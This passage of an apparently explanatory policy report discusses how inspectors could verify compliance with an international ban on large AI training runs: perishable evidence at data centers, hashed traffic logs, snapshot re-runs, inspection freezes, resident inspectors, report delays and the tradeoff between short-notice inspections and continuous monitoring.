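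### What remains after a run

At a declared data center, large numbers of chips are legal, so inspectors have to find out what the chips computed.

| Evidence | How easily it disappears | What it shows |
|---|---|---|
| Building, power lines, cooling | Hardly at all in a week | That someone could have trained a large model there |
| Chips and cables | Over days, with trucks | How large a run the site could do |
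| Outside records of electricity use | Not under the operator's control, if another company holds them | That the chips were busy |
| The computation itself | At once, when the operator stops it | What the chips were doing |
| Logs | In seconds, unless there are copies elsewhere | What the operator recorded |
| The finished model | Never for certain, since copies may exist | That someone trained it, but not always where |

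Sarin leaves lasting, incriminating traces. In a data center, the evidence that lasts longest does the least to prove a violation, because a forbidden training run uses the same chips, cables and power as a permitted one.

A model is also easy to copy. One with a trillion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, takes up about 2 terabytes if each parameter takes two bytes. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) describes 100 gigabits a second as a typical speed for a link at the edge of a data center. Copying the whole model out over one such link would take under three minutes. Someone could also carry the model out on a drive in their pocket, which inspectors with the chemical treaty's powers could not search.

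It is hard to prove that every copy of a model has been deleted. Inspectors can watch a host destroy a forbidden chemical weapon, but if they watch it erase a forbidden model, they still won't know whether another copy exists abroad. That is a strong reason to get inspectors there before the training run ends. Early arrival mattered less for the nuclear and chemical treaties.

### Keeping the evidence until inspectors arrive

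Faster inspectors are one answer to evidence that disappears. The other is to arrange in advance for the evidence to survive.

**Sealed logs.** A *hash* is a short code that a computer calculates from a file. If anyone changes the file, its hash changes too, but nobody can work out the contents from the hash. An operator could send the other side hashes of its logs every day. It could still delete a log afterward, but then it couldn't give inspectors the original or a false one that matched the hash.

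Cankaya and colleagues propose to do this with all the traffic entering and leaving a data center. Devices on the cables would calculate the hashes and send only those to the inspectors, while the operator kept the original data. Later, inspectors could pick records at random, and the operator would have to send the originals to a secure facility that checked them without showing them to anyone. If the operator misreported one record in 1,000, checking 3,200 would catch at least one false record about 96 percent of the time (1 − 0.999<sup>3,200</sup>).

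The design is meant to work without either side having to trust the other's chips. Simple optical splitters let the operator see exactly what the device sends to the inspectors. The device also changes the timing of messages and rewrites some of the technical fields around them, because an operator could use either to send out hidden information.

These devices would make it hard to send the results of a secret run out over the cables, provided that someone also guards the doors and makes sure there is no other connection. They would not stop the run itself. The records would also be hard to check, because repeating an AI computation doesn't always give exactly the same result, and a cheater could hide information in the differences. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months.

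Developers already save snapshots of a model during training. If they also deposited a hash of each one, inspectors could later take two consecutive snapshots, rerun the training between them and see whether they got the same result. Rerunning 1 percent of a 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP run takes 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP. A trusted cluster of 1,000 H100s could do that in 2.9 days, within the 84 hours that the Chemical Weapons Convention allows for an inspection. This would test the developer's description of a declared run, but it wouldn't reveal an undeclared one.

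Under New START, the host had to stop moving missiles within an hour of learning which base the inspectors had chosen. An AI agreement could similarly forbid operators from deleting logs, moving chips or changing cables once they were notified of an inspection.

A forbidden run could finish during the freeze if the chips may keep computing, but stopping them would make an honest operator pay for someone else's suspicion. By MIRI's 2025 figures, an H100 costs about $31,000, so 100,000 of them cost about $3.1 billion. Spread over five years of use, five idle days would waste roughly $8.6 million, before counting lost customers. That might be acceptable once, but not for the dozens of false alarms a year that an automatic trigger could produce. The host would also be enforcing the freeze on itself until inspectors arrived, so the freeze would mean little without sealed logs to check compliance.

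Resident inspectors, who would live near the site as the Americans did at Votkinsk, could copy logs within minutes of an alarm and make it riskier to move chips at night. They would need little new technology, but they would still need records to check, because a person standing beside a rack can't tell what it is computing.

Cameras, power meters and network sensors could monitor a data center continuously. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) rates remote video inspection, including live tours that an auditor directs, as "relatively established." A video tour could begin within hours of a request and would be a good way to check that declared chips were still in place.

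Monitoring the computation itself is much less advanced. MIRI's *Summary* of its verification research says that chips could report their location or activity, but that a well-funded attacker could extract the secret key from a current chip and use it to fake the reports. In *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector*, Cankaya reports that about 40 people at a workshop agreed on a general plan for an operator to declare its work and inspectors to check it with devices they add to the data center. He says the technical demonstrations are at a very early stage and the field is short of people and money.

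| Method | Ready in late 2026? | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Sealed logs of all traffic | Published design, no working device yet | Needs guards at the doors, and a way to rerun work exactly |
| Saved snapshots | Developers already make them, but an outside check of a whole run is unproven | Misses undeclared runs |
| Freeze from notice | Needs only a rule | The host enforces it until inspectors arrive |
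| Resident inspectors | Yes, if governments agree | Can't see what chips compute |
| Continuous monitoring | Cameras and video, yes; secure chips, no | A capable government could tamper with today's chips |

Governments could start with a freeze, resident inspectors and cameras, which need no new technology and would protect the physical evidence within months of an agreement. Protecting the digital evidence, which inspectors at a declared site need most, would take longer.

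### A report that takes a month

Inspectors also need time to report their findings after they enter a site. On the slowest timeline under the Chemical Weapons Convention, the final report arrives about 38 days after the notice of inspection. In that time, a cluster of 100,000 chips could do 1.3 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, and a cluster of a million chips could do ten times as much.

AI also improves during those weeks. In November 2026, METR estimated in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* that AI time horizons double about every 3.6 months. A time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would need, that a model has a 50 percent chance of completing. At that rate, time horizons would grow about 27 percent in 38 days. A horizon of 27 hours, about the best for public models when METR wrote, would grow to about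 34 hours.

A month-old report would still concern a model close to the best available, and governments could still act on it. A longer procedure would make the report much less useful. The test ban treaty's longest inspection could end as late as 134 days after the request, by which time the horizon would have more than doubled.

The greater danger is that people could copy the forbidden model or use it to develop its successor before the report arrives. An AI agreement would therefore need a way to act on early findings. The chemical treaty's preliminary report is a useful precedent, especially if the AI agreement kept the freeze in force until governments had read such a report.

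### Backup or main tool?

Most proposals use inspections to support other measures. Of the eight that Koopmanschap and Barten compare, seven include inspectors at the sites, six include challenge inspections and five include tamper-proof cameras. They think it would be technically sufficient to put every AI chip in a monitored building, watch its work continuously and cut the power wherever monitoring can't give assurance. Inspectors would then not need to arrive before a training run ended, because monitoring would already be in place when it started. Challenge inspections would mainly be used to investigate alarms and search for undeclared sites.

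The arithmetic supports this view for thresholds like MIRI's, because if a violation takes seven hours, a team that has to fly in can only investigate it afterward. But Koopmanschap and Barten deliberately leave out legal, commercial and political obstacles, and continuous monitoring faces the most of these. A government that would accept an occasional visit might well refuse to let foreigners permanently monitor the computers that its companies and army depend on.

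An agreement could rely more on inspections if it set a very high threshold and required states to declare every site that could reach it. If it banned training runs above 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP, even a data center with a million H100 equivalents would need 29 days to reach the limit. Epoch AI's data include only about seven data centers with at least half that capacity, counting those due by mid-November 2026.

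Short-notice visits to seven sites are well within what inspectorates have managed before. If inspectors made 18 visits a year, New START's quota, at random times and to random sites, the chance that at least one would reach the right site during a given 90-day run would be about 48 percent. For a 29-day run, it would be about 19 percent. With 100 visits, fewer than half the OPCW's routine industry inspections for 2026, the chances would rise to about 97 and 68 percent. The host could still pause the run before each visit, so inspectors would also need sealed logs, which they could check afterward. That would be much less intrusive than having someone watch the chips all year.

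The weakness of this approach is that a high threshold gets out of date. Magic's *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026) reports that the AI developer matched a leading open model from DeepSeek with about 50 times less computation. By Magic's comparison, the run used about half as much computation as GPT-3's, or roughly 1.5 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP, well below the threshold for MIRI's ban on new runs. It would take about an hour on 100,000 H100s.

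If the computation needed for a given ability keeps falling threefold a year, a run that needs 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP today will need about 3.7 × 10<sup>25</sup> in three years. The same million chips could then finish it in 26 hours instead of 29 days. If the largest clusters also kept doubling every seven months, the training time would fall about tenfold a year. An agreement that relied on inspections alone would have to keep lowering its threshold to cover the same abilities, and each reduction would leave inspectors less time and give them more sites to visit. Epoch AI projects that about 30 notable models will have passed 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP by the start of 2027, and more than 200 by the start of 2030.
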